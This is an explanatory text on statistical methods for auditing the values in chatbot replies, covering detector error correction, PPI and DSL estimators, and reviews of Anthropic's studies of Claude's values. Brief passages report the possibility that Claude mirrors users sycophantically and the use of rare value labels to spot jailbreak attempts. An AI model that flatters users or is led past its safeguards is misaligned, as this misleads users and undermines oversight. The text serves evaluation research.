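A purely random sample of a few hundred replies contains too few cases of a rare value to estimate the detector's miss rate precisely. If 3% of replies express tradition, 400 random replies will contain about 12 cases. If the detector misses 3 of them, the estimated miss rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 53%. With 25 misses in 100 cases, the interval would be about 18% to 34%. To find more cases, the auditor can label a larger share of the replies that the detector marked. The sample must still include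 some unmarked replies, since only they can reveal misses. If people label half of the marked replies and one in 50 of the unmarked ones, each unmarked reply in the sample should count 25 times as much as a marked one.

The auditor should calculate error rates separately for every group the audit will compare, such as two models, two languages, or short and long replies. A detector with a false positive rate of 10% for both models can still be used to compare them, but if the rate is 5% for a terse model and 20% for a polite one, the detector will show a difference in values even if the models express the same values.

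As an easy extra check, the auditor can add or remove a sympathetic opening in a few hundred replies while leaving the advice unchanged. If the care labels change with the opening, the detector is measuring sympathetic wording rather than care in the advice. For other languages, speakers of the language should label the original replies, because labels on translations would miss whatever the translation lost.

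If a detector fails on chatbot replies, training it further on a few hundred labelled replies may be enough to fix it. In the 2022 experiments by Liscio and colleagues, a classifier trained on six topics needed only 10% of the tweets on a seventh, around 500, to match one trained on 90% of that topic alone. The auditor needs separate labelled replies to test the retrained detector. Retraining also makes the detector worse on its old domains, so an auditor who wants to compare chatbots with tweets or news has to measure its errors there again.

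## How detection errors distort counts of values, and how to correct them

An audit usually reports rates, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that express care. A detector's misses lower such a rate and its false alarms raise it, but the two rarely cancel out, because misses come only from texts that express the value and false alarms only from texts that don't:

observed rate = prevalence × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

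Skorski and Landowska estimate that Claude Sonnet 4 missed 7.2% of the tweets that expressed care and wrongly marked care in 35.8% of the other tweets. Suppose a detector with these error rates labels 10,000 chatbot replies, of which 1,000 express care. It would correctly mark 928 of those 1,000 and wrongly mark 3,222 of the other 9,000. The measured rate of care would be 41.5% instead of 10%, and only 22% of the marked replies would express care.

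| True share with care | Reported share | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.8% | 0% |
| 1% | 36.4% | 3% |
| 10% | 41.5% | 22% |
| 50% | 64.3% | 72% |
| 90% | 87.1% | 96% |

This detector overstates care whenever the true share is below 83% and understates it above that. It also understates changes, because a ten-point rise in the true share raises the reported share by only 5.7 points.

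For rare values, false positives matter far more than misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that goes to content that breaks its rules. If one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong.

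A detector can produce a correct total while misclassifying many individual texts. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a test of language models as annotators, the model Zephyr labeled 43.0% of tweets as hate speech, exactly the true share. Yet it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly labeled 23.9% of the others as hateful. These errors balanced only because hate speech was so common in that collection. With the same error rates and a true share of 10%, Zephyr would label 28% of tweets as hate speech.

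### Working backwards from the reported rate

An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the formula for prevalence:

prevalence = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

In the care example, this gives (0.415 − 0.358) ÷ (1 − 0.072 − 0.358) = 0.057 ÷ 0.570 = 0.10, the true share.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when a language model grades other models' answers. Corrections of this kind can change a finding substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used human reviews to adjust a model's labels for 2,977 British police logs, and the estimated share of logs with signs of substance misuse fell from 12.8% to 5.0%.

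Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. As a rule of thumb, it corrects that rate once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of it. In the care example, the false positive rate is 86% of the reported rate.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.57 multiplies the variance by 1 ÷ 0.57², or about three. With 10,000 replies, the 95% margin of error widens from 1.0 to 1.7 points.

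That assumes the auditor knows the error rates exactly. In practice, they come from a limited number of texts that people have checked, and Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty:

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r) ÷ m₁] ÷ (1 − r − f)²

Here p is the observed rate among n machine-labelled texts, θ is the corrected prevalence, and f and r are the false positive and false negative rates. People checked m₀ texts without the value and m₁ with it. If they check 200 random replies and find care in 20, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points, no matter how many replies the detector labels. Counting the human labels on those 200 replies gives a margin of 4 points, so an auditor would do better to ignore a detector this inaccurate.

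Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on real data. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, none of the seven language models was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The correction also fails when the error rates come from another kind of text. On Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly marked care in only 15.2% of the comments without it, and missed it in 5.3% of the comments that expressed it. If 10% of comments express care, the model would mark it in 23.2%. Correcting that figure with the error rates from tweets gives an impossible −22%.

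A negative share at least reveals the mistake, unless the software rounds it up to zero. Smaller mismatches are harder to notice. If the true false positive rate on the replies were 40% instead of 35.8%, the corrected estimate would be a plausible 17%.

### When two models only seem to differ

Suppose two chatbots both express care in 10% of their replies, and the detector misses 7.2% of those replies from each. The first writes tersely, and the detector wrongly marks care in 26% of its other replies. The second opens with sympathetic phrases, which raise that rate to 36%. The reported rates are 32.7% and 41.7%, so the second chatbot appears to express care nine percentage points more often.

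More data would not help. With 10,000 replies from each chatbot, the gap is about 13 times its standard error, so it would pass any ordinary significance test.

Correcting both chatbots' measured rates with the same average error rates widens the gap between them. With a false positive rate of 31% for both, the estimates become 2.7% and 17.3%, almost 15 points apart. Only correcting each chatbot's measured rate with its own error rates brings both estimates back to 10%.

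In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found an even more serious failure in real data. Language models graded the answers of two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. But with Mistral Large as the grader, the raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

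These were grades for correctness, but the arithmetic is the same for value labels. Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate for each model, along with the difference between the two models and its confidence interval. If the difference is large, the same error rates can't be used to correct both models' counts. Shared rates can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction turned a near tie into a clear lead for Qwen.

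### Combining machine labels with a human sample

Two newer methods use human labels to correct the estimate directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with a large set of machine-labelled texts and a small random sample from the same collection that has both machine and human labels. For a share of texts, the estimate is:

estimate = machine rate in the large set − (machine rate − human rate in the small sample)

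Suppose the detector marks care in 41.5% of 10,000 replies. In a separate random sample of 400, it marks 166 replies (41.5%), while people find care in only 40 of the same 400 (10%). The detector's rate is 31.5 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 replies is 41.5 − 31.5 = 10%.

The 95% confidence interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ 400 + variance of the machine labels ÷ 10,000)

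An error here is the machine label minus the human label, so it is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. In large samples, the interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever mistakes the detector makes. This guarantee requires correct human labels and a random sample, and the auditor must not have used that sample to build or tune the detector. An auditor who used the 400 labels to improve the prompt would need new ones.

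Valid intervals can still be wide. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for yes-or-no labels, which implies a margin of 4.8 points in the care example, compared with 2.9 points for the 400 human labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the machine labels an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = λ × machine rate in the large set + (human rate − λ × machine rate in the small sample)

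Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, so the auditor can choose the λ that minimizes variance. In the care example, the best λ is about 0.2, which gives a margin of 2.8 points. The 10,000 machine labels improve precision about as much as 50 more human labels would. A detector with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate would reduce the margin to 1.6 points, which would take about 1,300 human labels without the machine labels.

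Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, lets the auditor check some texts more often than others. An auditor could, for example, have people read one in ten marked replies and one in 100 unmarked ones. The method works in three steps:

1. A statistical model predicts the human label of each reply from the machine label and other information, such as the reply's length. The replies are in several groups, and the predictions for each group come from a model trained on the others.
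2. Each reply gets an adjusted label. Without a human label, this is the prediction g. With a human label Y, it is g + (Y − g) ÷ π, where π is the probability with which the auditor selected that reply for checking.
3. The auditor averages the adjusted labels, or uses them in a regression, for instance to compare two chatbots on replies of similar length.

If the prediction for a marked reply is 0.22 and π is 0.1, the adjusted label is 8.02 when people find care in the reply and −1.98 when they don't. These numbers make no sense as labels for single replies, but on average the adjustments remove the errors in the predictions, because each checked reply also represents nine unchecked ones. The method gives valid confidence intervals in large samples even if the predictions are poor, as long as the auditor knows every π and none is zero.

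Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 text-classification datasets, using 100 human labels for each. For toxic language, the raw machine labels were off by 34.8 points, and the method removed almost all of this bias. But its typical error was 4.9 points, only slightly below the 5.0 points from using the human labels alone. For misinformation, where the machine labels were more accurate, the typical error was 4.3 points with the method and 5.0 with the human labels alone.

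Neither method lets an auditor reuse an old human sample when prevalence has changed. In a sample where half of the replies express care, the same detector overestimates the share by only 14.3 points on average. Subtracting that from the detector's estimate of 41.5% gives 27%, although the true share is 10%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 10%, because it uses the two error rates, which haven't changed in this example.

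### Do the corrections beat human labels alone?

Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on four datasets, with labels from BERT and three language models. They measured how close each method's regression results came to those from a fully human-labelled dataset. On average, both methods did better than the available human labels alone, and design-based supervised learning usually did best. But on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the human labels alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 human labels.

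In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers would reach the right conclusions using labels from 18 language models, covering 2,361 hypotheses from 37 social science labelling tasks. Uncorrected labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Where there was no real difference, GPT-4o's labels produced a statistically significant one in 26% of cases, compared with the 5% expected from a valid test at the usual threshold.

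The corrections brought false findings down to about the intended level but also missed many more real effects. Using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels gave the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that used machine labels.

The studies measured different things, so both results can be right. An estimate can move closer to the truth on average and still be too imprecise to show a significant difference. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and more accurate ones should make the corrections more useful. But high accuracy isn't enough, since some tasks with F1 scores above 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

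### How many labels a rare value needs

The number of cases needed to estimate an error rate r within a margin h is:

cases = 1.96² × r(1 − r) ÷ h²

To estimate a miss rate of about 20% to within five percentage points, an auditor needs 246 texts that express the value. If 1% of replies express it, annotators have to read about 24,600 random replies to find that many, which takes each annotator 410 hours at a minute per reply. For a margin of ten points, about 6,200 replies are enough.

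The false positive rate is easier to estimate than the miss rate, because nearly every reply lacks the value, but the estimate has to be much more precise. Suppose a detector misses 20% of replies with the value and wrongly flags 2% of those without it. If the true share is 1%, the detector reports 2.8%. An auditor who estimates the false positive rate at 2.5% instead of 2% would get a corrected share of only 0.4%. Checking 3,000 replies without the value still leaves a margin of error of that same half a percentage point. For a value found in one reply in 1,000, 3,000 such replies would not be enough even if none were wrongly flagged. The false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%, in which case half of the flagged replies would be wrong.

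Pinterest reduces this labelling work by favouring items that its safety models score as risky and then reweighting the results. This found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Favouring risky items too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting items in proportion to the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Using the fourth power of the score instead made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few items with a tiny chance of selection carried enormous weights.

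Errors in the human labels also distort results more when a value is rare. If 10% of texts express a value, and annotators find 90% of those texts but wrongly mark 5% of the others, a third of the positives in the reference set are false. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025), a medical study, found that reference labels with these error rates could shift a classifier's measured sensitivity (1 − false negative rate) from its true value by up to 37 percentage points.

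Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose having an expert recheck a random part of the human-labeled sample. Their method uses the expert's labels to correct the human labels, and the corrected human labels to correct the machine's. In their tests, the method reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels.

### Testing hundreds of values at once

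If an auditor compares two chatbots on 300 values and tests each at the 5% level, about 15 differences will be significant by chance even if the chatbots are identical. With the 3,307 open-ended labels that Huang and colleagues collected, about 165 differences would be.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 300 values, a difference counts only if its p-value is below 0.05 ÷ 300, or about 0.00017. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it hides many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

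p-value ≤ rank ÷ number of tests × 0.05

If the 20th smallest of 300 p-values is 0.003, it passes because it is below its limit of 0.0033. If no larger p-value passes its own limit, the auditor reports the 20 differences with the smallest p-values. The auditor can expect at most about one of them to be false if the tests are independent or positively correlated.

Neither method deals with detector errors. The false nine-point difference in care would pass both, and would reappear in new replies, because the detector marks the two chatbots' replies at different rates. At the false positive rate Baumann and colleagues found for GPT-4o, about 80 of 300 values with no real difference would appear to differ, rather than 15.

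Trying several detectors raises the chance of a false result. By choosing among 18 models and a few rewordings of the prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses for which there was no real effect. They recommend choosing the models and prompts before the analysis and reporting every combination tested.

An auditor can have people label one random sample of replies for all 300 values, since annotators can mark several values in each reply, but the sample will contain too few cases of the rare values. It is more practical to combine narrow values into broader groups before the analysis, or to use the first comparison to find differences worth checking. The auditor can then choose the few differences that matter most and have people label new replies from both chatbots for those values, without telling them which chatbot wrote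 each reply.

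## Auditing values in real conversations with AI systems

The first audits of values in model output used prompts that researchers had written. In *Moral Mimicry* (2022), Gabriel Simmons gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models and Meta's OPT models a liberal or a conservative identity and measured how often their answers used words from each foundation in Moral Foundations Theory. The mix changed with the identity, broadly as the theory predicts for American liberals and conservatives.

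*Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (Zihao He and colleagues, 2024) compared the emotional and moral tone of text from 36 language models with that of tweets by liberals and conservatives. The models differed from both groups more than the groups differed from each other. Prompting a model to take one side's perspective didn't remove the gap, and the models still leaned towards the liberal tone.

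If a few words about politics can change a model's moral vocabulary, its score depends heavily on the prompts. To learn which values people encounter when they use a chatbot, an auditor needs the questions they ask it.

### Extracting values from 308,210 conversations

For *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues at Anthropic took a random sample of 700,000 conversations that people with free and Pro accounts had with Claude during one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91% of them. The team used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which a language model reads the conversations and researchers see only aggregated results. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested the tool on artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. That figure doesn't apply to values, which are harder to identify than topics.

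Claude 3.5 Haiku first sorted the conversations by how much judgement they required:

1. Purely objective, such as naming the capital of France.
2. Mostly objective, such as debugging a function.
3. Mostly subjective, such as planning two weeks in Italy.
4. Purely subjective, such as deciding whether to change careers.

The researchers kept conversations at levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210. People who checked the filter's decisions to keep or drop 90 conversations agreed with 97.8% of them.

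The filter is broader than "subjective" suggests. In one conversation from a public collection of chat logs, a user asks for a shorter product title for an artificial cake. The filter kept it, and the detector found helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence in the replies. Few people would call this a conversation about values, but it counts toward the totals in the same way as one about leaving a marriage.

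Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the assistant's values in each conversation. Its prompt covered four kinds of evidence:

- The assistant endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them.
- It promotes values through its own choices and framing.
- It adds considerations that the user hadn't mentioned.
- It redirects a request in a way that implies a value.

The labelling model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, followed by its labels or "none". It answered "none" for only 1.4% of conversations and otherwise found about four values in each.

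For users, the prompt limited the labelling model to values they had stated outright, because Huang and colleagues didn't want to infer private beliefs. Under this stricter rule, the model found an average of 1.48 values per conversation, and none in 54.9% of conversations. The gap between Claude and its users therefore comes at least partly from the difference in prompts.

Another prompt had the model classify how the assistant responded to the user's values, from strong support to strong resistance. This prompt also let the model consider values that the user strongly implied, and the model found user values in 64.3% of conversations. So two reasonable prompts give different estimates of the share of conversations in which users express values, 45% and 64%.

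### From 3,307 labels to five groups

To organise the labels, Huang and colleagues turned each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then used k-means clustering to group labels whose numbers were close together. Claude 3.5 Haiku proposed a broader category for each cluster and merged duplicates. It then assigned every label to a category and renamed the categories to fit their final contents. The researchers repeated this until they had five categories, and edited unclear names by hand.

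They had specified four levels, with each level smaller than the one below by the same ratio:

ratio = (5 ÷ 3,307)^(1/3) ≈ 0.115

This would give about 380 and 44 categories at the two middle levels, but the published hierarchy has 266 and 26, probably because the model merged many duplicates. The five top groups are practical (31.4% of all value labels), epistemic (values about knowledge and reasoning, 22.2%), social (21.4%), protective (13.9%) and personal (11.1%).

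A different set of categories would change these shares. "Transparency", for example, could reasonably count as epistemic, social or protective. The individual labels are closer to the data, and the five most common are helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%).

### Which values go with which tasks

Because some labels are so common, a raw count would put helpfulness near the top for almost every task. Huang and colleagues instead calculated how far each combination of value and task departed from what chance would produce:

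residual = (O − E) ÷ √[E × (1 − p) × (1 − q)]

O is the number of times the value occurred with the task, and E is the number expected if the value and task were unrelated. p is the value's share of all observations, and q is the task's share.

Suppose a table contains one million value labels, of which 10,000 come from relationship advice and 2,000 are "healthy boundaries". By chance, 20 of those 2,000 would be expected to come from relationship advice. If 200 actually do, the residual is 180 ÷ √(20 × 0.998 × 0.99), or about 40. Huang and colleagues counted a residual as significant only above 4.33, a Bonferroni threshold for 3,307 comparisons.

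They found that "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology. These links make sense, which is some evidence that the labels reflect the content of the replies.

The residuals can't be used to rank the links by strength, because a residual also grows with the amount of data. With a tenth as many labels in the invented example, "healthy boundaries" would still be ten times as common as expected in relationship advice, but its residual would fall from 40 to 13. Huang and colleagues nevertheless use residuals to describe the link between historical accuracy and controversial history (24.55) as stronger than the one between creative collaboration and science fiction (20.73). The ratio O ÷ E, with a margin of error, would measure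 strength better.

### Support, resistance and attempts to get round safeguards

Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of the subjective conversations and mildly supported them in 14.5%. It acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6% and reframed them in 6.6%, often when someone wanted advice about mental health or relationships. It mildly resisted them in 2.4% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. In the remaining 35.7%, the labelling model detected no user values for Claude to respond to.

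Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted harmful or explicit content. When users expressed values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", Claude responded with values such as "ethical boundaries" and "harm prevention". Because every refusal counted as strong resistance under the prompt, the 3.0% figure for strong resistance includes both arguments about values and plain refusals to help.

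Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of supportive conversations and 1.2% of those with strong resistance. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is suitable responsiveness or sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Some of it may also come from the method, because under the prompt, helping a user achieve a value counts as expressing it. If someone wants a more efficient filing system and Claude designs one, both are labeled with "efficiency".

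A few rare labels, such as "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation", clearly conflicted with Claude's training. Most occurred in around 0.01% of conversations, or about 30 of the 308,210. They tended to cluster around particular tasks, and the researchers passed them to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). In a post about the study, Anthropic suggests that the method could help it spot and patch jailbreaks.

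Finding jailbreaks may be the most practical use of open-ended labels, since nobody would have put "amorality" on a list of values to look for in an assistant. The labels can suggest which conversations to check, but they aren't reliable measurements. A false positive rate of one in 10,000 would be enough to produce all 30 cases, and a villain's speech in a short story could get the same label as a jailbreak. Clio also removes answers that occur in only one or a few conversations, so a jailbreak that only one person has discovered would not appear.

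### When the mix of tasks changes the result

Huang and colleagues also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two other models, and concluded that Claude 3 Opus was more "values-laden" because it both supported and resisted users more often. They then repeated the comparison for two tasks, using their main sample to represent 3.5 Sonnet:

| | 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations: strong support | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
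| All subjective conversations: strong resistance | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing: strong support | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Creative writing: strong resistance | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development: strong support | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Software development: strong resistance | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Overall, Opus strongly resisted users three to five times as often as the other models did, but it did so slightly less often than they did within both creative writing and software development. People used Opus for different things than the other models, mainly academic papers and fiction, and only a small share of its conversations can have been about software, where resistance is rare. The table doesn't show whether the overall difference would remain if the models were compared within every task. Opus also strongly supported users more often overall, and this was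 true within creative writing but not software development.

### What the human check covered

To validate the value labels, six people reviewed the detector's output for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They judged the output acceptable in 98.8% of cases for Claude's values, 93.8% for users' values and 90.0% for the type of response.

The reviewers saw the detector's answers before giving their own. They were told to think of the values they would have named, then check that the output covered these and didn't infer too much or too little. This test is much easier to pass than one where reviewers name the values independently. For the career reply at the start of this subject, about the start-up and the baby due in March, one list might be "financial stability, family responsibility, personal ambition" and another "prudence, open communication, compromise". A reviewer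 could accept both, although they share no labels and would produce different counts.

A score of 98.8% therefore means the lists were nearly always defensible. It doesn't give a false positive or false negative rate for any single value, so nobody can use it to correct the reported rates. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't measure how closely the six reviewers agreed. Conversations from people who submit feedback may also be unusual, perhaps because something went especially well or badly.

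The check is weakest for rare categories. Only two or three of 80 typical conversations would involve strong resistance, too few to estimate how often the detector mislabels it. The overall error rate for response types is 10%, more than three times the reported 3.0% share of strong resistance. If even a small part of those errors mostly added cases of strong resistance, or mostly missed them, the 3.0% could be far off.

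### If Claude writes a prayer, is devotion its value?

The reviewers also found a problem that better accuracy wouldn't solve. Someone asks Claude for a prayer, Claude writes one, and the detector marks "religious devotion". Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that guides a response, and devotion certainly guides the wording of a prayer. They are less sure that Claude holds this value, but they see some acceptance in its willingness to write the prayer, because Claude refuses content it strongly disagrees with.

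That kind of acceptance is very broad. A model that writes a Catholic prayer, a Hindu blessing and a humanist funeral speech has accepted all three. A high count for devotion would then mostly reflect how many users asked for prayers, so a model with more religious users would seem more religious.

The prompts also treat users and Claude differently. When listing users' values, the labelling model had to ignore text that users had shared for editing but hadn't written themselves. The main prompt for Claude's values doesn't exclude text that Claude wrote to order.

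Huang and colleagues ran a second prompt that counts only values the assistant states explicitly. It excludes ordinary politeness and any text that is only as value-laden as the user's instructions require. Intellectual honesty (2.6%), harm prevention (0.9%) and epistemic humility, or admitting the limits of one's knowledge (0.8%), are among the most common values in these results, while the service values that led the main list largely drop out. In one example, a user wants Claude's help to prove that Islam forbids currency trading, and Claude presents both views and recommends asking a scholar. The main prompt yields epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise for this response, while the stricter prompt yields only epistemic humility and deference to expertise.

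The stricter prompt avoids the problem with the prayer but misses advice that favours a value without naming it. For example, it would not detect security as a value if an assistant always suggested the safer of two jobs but never explained why.

An auditor could instead label what the reply adds to the request. A request for a prayer for a sick neighbour already calls for devotion, but a line asking for patience with the neighbour's difficult relatives would be an addition. If such lines kept appearing in prayers for different users, the auditor would learn something about the model. The same test works for marketing copy, where the reviewers found it especially hard to separate the assistant's values from the customer's. Annotators would have to judge what each request required, so they would probably disagree about that too.

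The problem also affects the figures on support. When users asked for persuasive text, such as social media posts, the detector often labelled Claude "strongly supportive" just for writing it. This could account for part of the 43.8% figure for Opus, which people used heavily for writing.

### Reducing 339 values to four axes

Anthropic's next study, *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), used a different method. The researchers grouped the earlier study's 3,307 labels by hand into 339 broader values. A Claude model then marked each value as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations, making about 105 million yes-or-no decisions.

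A fixed list makes the counts easier to compare, but this one comes from what older Claude models wrote in early 2025. If a newer model expresses a value that the older models didn't, the detector has no label for it. The original labels were also short English phrases, which Huang and colleagues warned might underrepresent other cultures. That risk matters more in the new study because it compares languages.

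The sample covered three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations per model and language pair. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* (2026), the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026. Equal groups make comparisons easier, but an average over the whole sample doesn't describe typical use, because English makes up only a twentieth of it.

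The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together. Replies that the detector marked as warm were often also encouraging and positive, and less often rigorous and accurate. Dimensionality reduction turns such patterns into a few axes. In the usual form of this method, a conversation's position on an axis is a weighted sum:

position = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₃₉x₃₃₉

Each x stands for one value, and each w is its weight on that axis. Encouragement might have a positive weight and accuracy a negative one, so a reply with more encouragement and less accuracy would be closer to the warm end.

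The researchers also controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Otherwise, a model that people use for poetry would seem warmer than one they use for tax returns. A common way to control for these is to score each conversation 1 if the detector finds a value and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract the rate expected for that task, topic and set of user values. Suppose Claude shows encouragement in 30% of conversations where a hopeful beginner wants feedback on a poem. Such a conversation would score 0.7 if the detector finds encouragement and −0.3 if it doesn't.

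The four axes are:

- **Deference and caution:** accommodating what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm.
- **Warmth and rigor:** encouragement and positive framing, or accuracy and precision.
- **Depth and brevity:** explaining in detail, or doing only what the user asked.
- **Candor and execution:** openness about uncertainty, or a polished result.

Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls. If that variation were spread evenly over 339 unrelated values, any four dimensions would capture only 1.2%, so the axes reflect real patterns in the labels. But they leave out the other 85%, so two models could have the same position on all four axes and still treat, say, loyalty to family very differently.

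The names of the axes suggest opposites, and Anthropic writes that values at one end generally become less common as those at the other become more common. The Decoder reports that this was true only of the first two axes. Depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, and so could candor and execution. Some values count towards more than one axis. For example, transparency counts towards rigor and candor, and accommodation towards deference and brevity.

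### How large are the differences?

The study reports each model's average position in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations. Opus 4.7 leans towards caution (0.24) and depth (0.23). Sonnet 4.6 leans towards warmth (0.17), deference (0.14) and brevity (0.14). Opus 4.6 leans less strongly, towards rigor (0.10), deference (0.09) and brevity (0.08).

Anthropic calls these differences small compared with the variation between conversations. On the deference–caution axis, the largest gap, between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, is 0.38 standard deviations. If the positions follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Differences among the three models account for only about 3% of the variation along this axis.

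With over 100,000 conversations per model, gaps of this size can't be due to chance, but they could arise because the detector's error rates differ between models, as with the terse and the sympathetic chatbot in the earlier example.

The text's description of Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most towards rigor doesn't fit the published figures. The three groups are equally large, so their positions should average about zero. With Sonnet 4.6 at 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 at 0.10 towards rigor, Opus 4.7 should be at only about 0.07 towards rigor.

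To make the axes more concrete, the researchers had the tool briefly describe how Claude expressed each value it marked, and then grouped similar descriptions. Opus 4.7 stood out for pushing back on false assumptions and mentioning risks that users hadn't asked about. Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed users' ideas, joked and offered comfort. These descriptions may be more useful to an auditor than positions on the axes, since two people can fairly easily check whether a reply contains an unrequested warning.

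Claude's responses differed most between languages on the warmth–rigor and candor–execution axes. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. It leaned towards candor in Dutch and towards execution in Indonesian. In Anthropic's example, two people want feedback on the same business plan, and the one who writes in Hindi may come away with a better impression of the plan than the one who writes in Russian.

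Anthropic doesn't know why the values Claude expresses differ between languages. Some languages may have had less training data or a different mix of texts. Claude may also be following different conversational norms, in which case some of the variation could be desirable. Anthropic's published principles for Claude don't specify how its values should vary by language.

Users could also account for part of the difference. The controls cover the task, the topic and the user's values, but not tone, and a friendly message may well get a friendlier reply. The controls are also machine-generated labels, which contain errors. Conversations labelled "career advice" might be about polishing a CV in one language and about arguing with one's parents in another, and subtracting the average for career advice would not remove that difference.

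### When Claude labels Claude

In both studies, a Claude model labelled Claude's conversations. The labeller in the second study, according to The Decoder, was Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models being compared.

A labelling model from the same family as the model being audited could distort the audit by over-reporting values that its training emphasised. Huang and colleagues mention that Claude might be predisposed to find helpfulness. The labelling model could also miss values that its training made seem normal. Suppose Claude models have been trained to favour the view that tired employees should put their own wellbeing before their duties. A labelling model with the same training might treat such advice to a tired nurse as common sense and not mark any value. The second error is worse for an audit because it hides the leanings that an outsider would most want to know about.

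Huang and colleagues reply that using Claude protected users' privacy and made the scale of the study possible. Their prompts didn't name the assistant as Claude, though they admit that Claude was often recognisable. They also suggest that Claude may label Claude's replies more accurately because it understands the principles behind them. This is plausible for recognising a reply's purpose, but it doesn't help with assumptions that both models share. Human reviewers could catch those, and they might have caught more if they had named the values before seeing Claude's labels.

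The objection applies less to comparisons than to totals. If Sonnet 4.6 overcounted warmth by the same amount in all three models, the differences between them would stay the same. The comparisons would be skewed if the labelling model used its own style as the neutral baseline and labelled caution mainly in Opus 4.7, or if it labelled politeness as warmth in Hindi but not in English.

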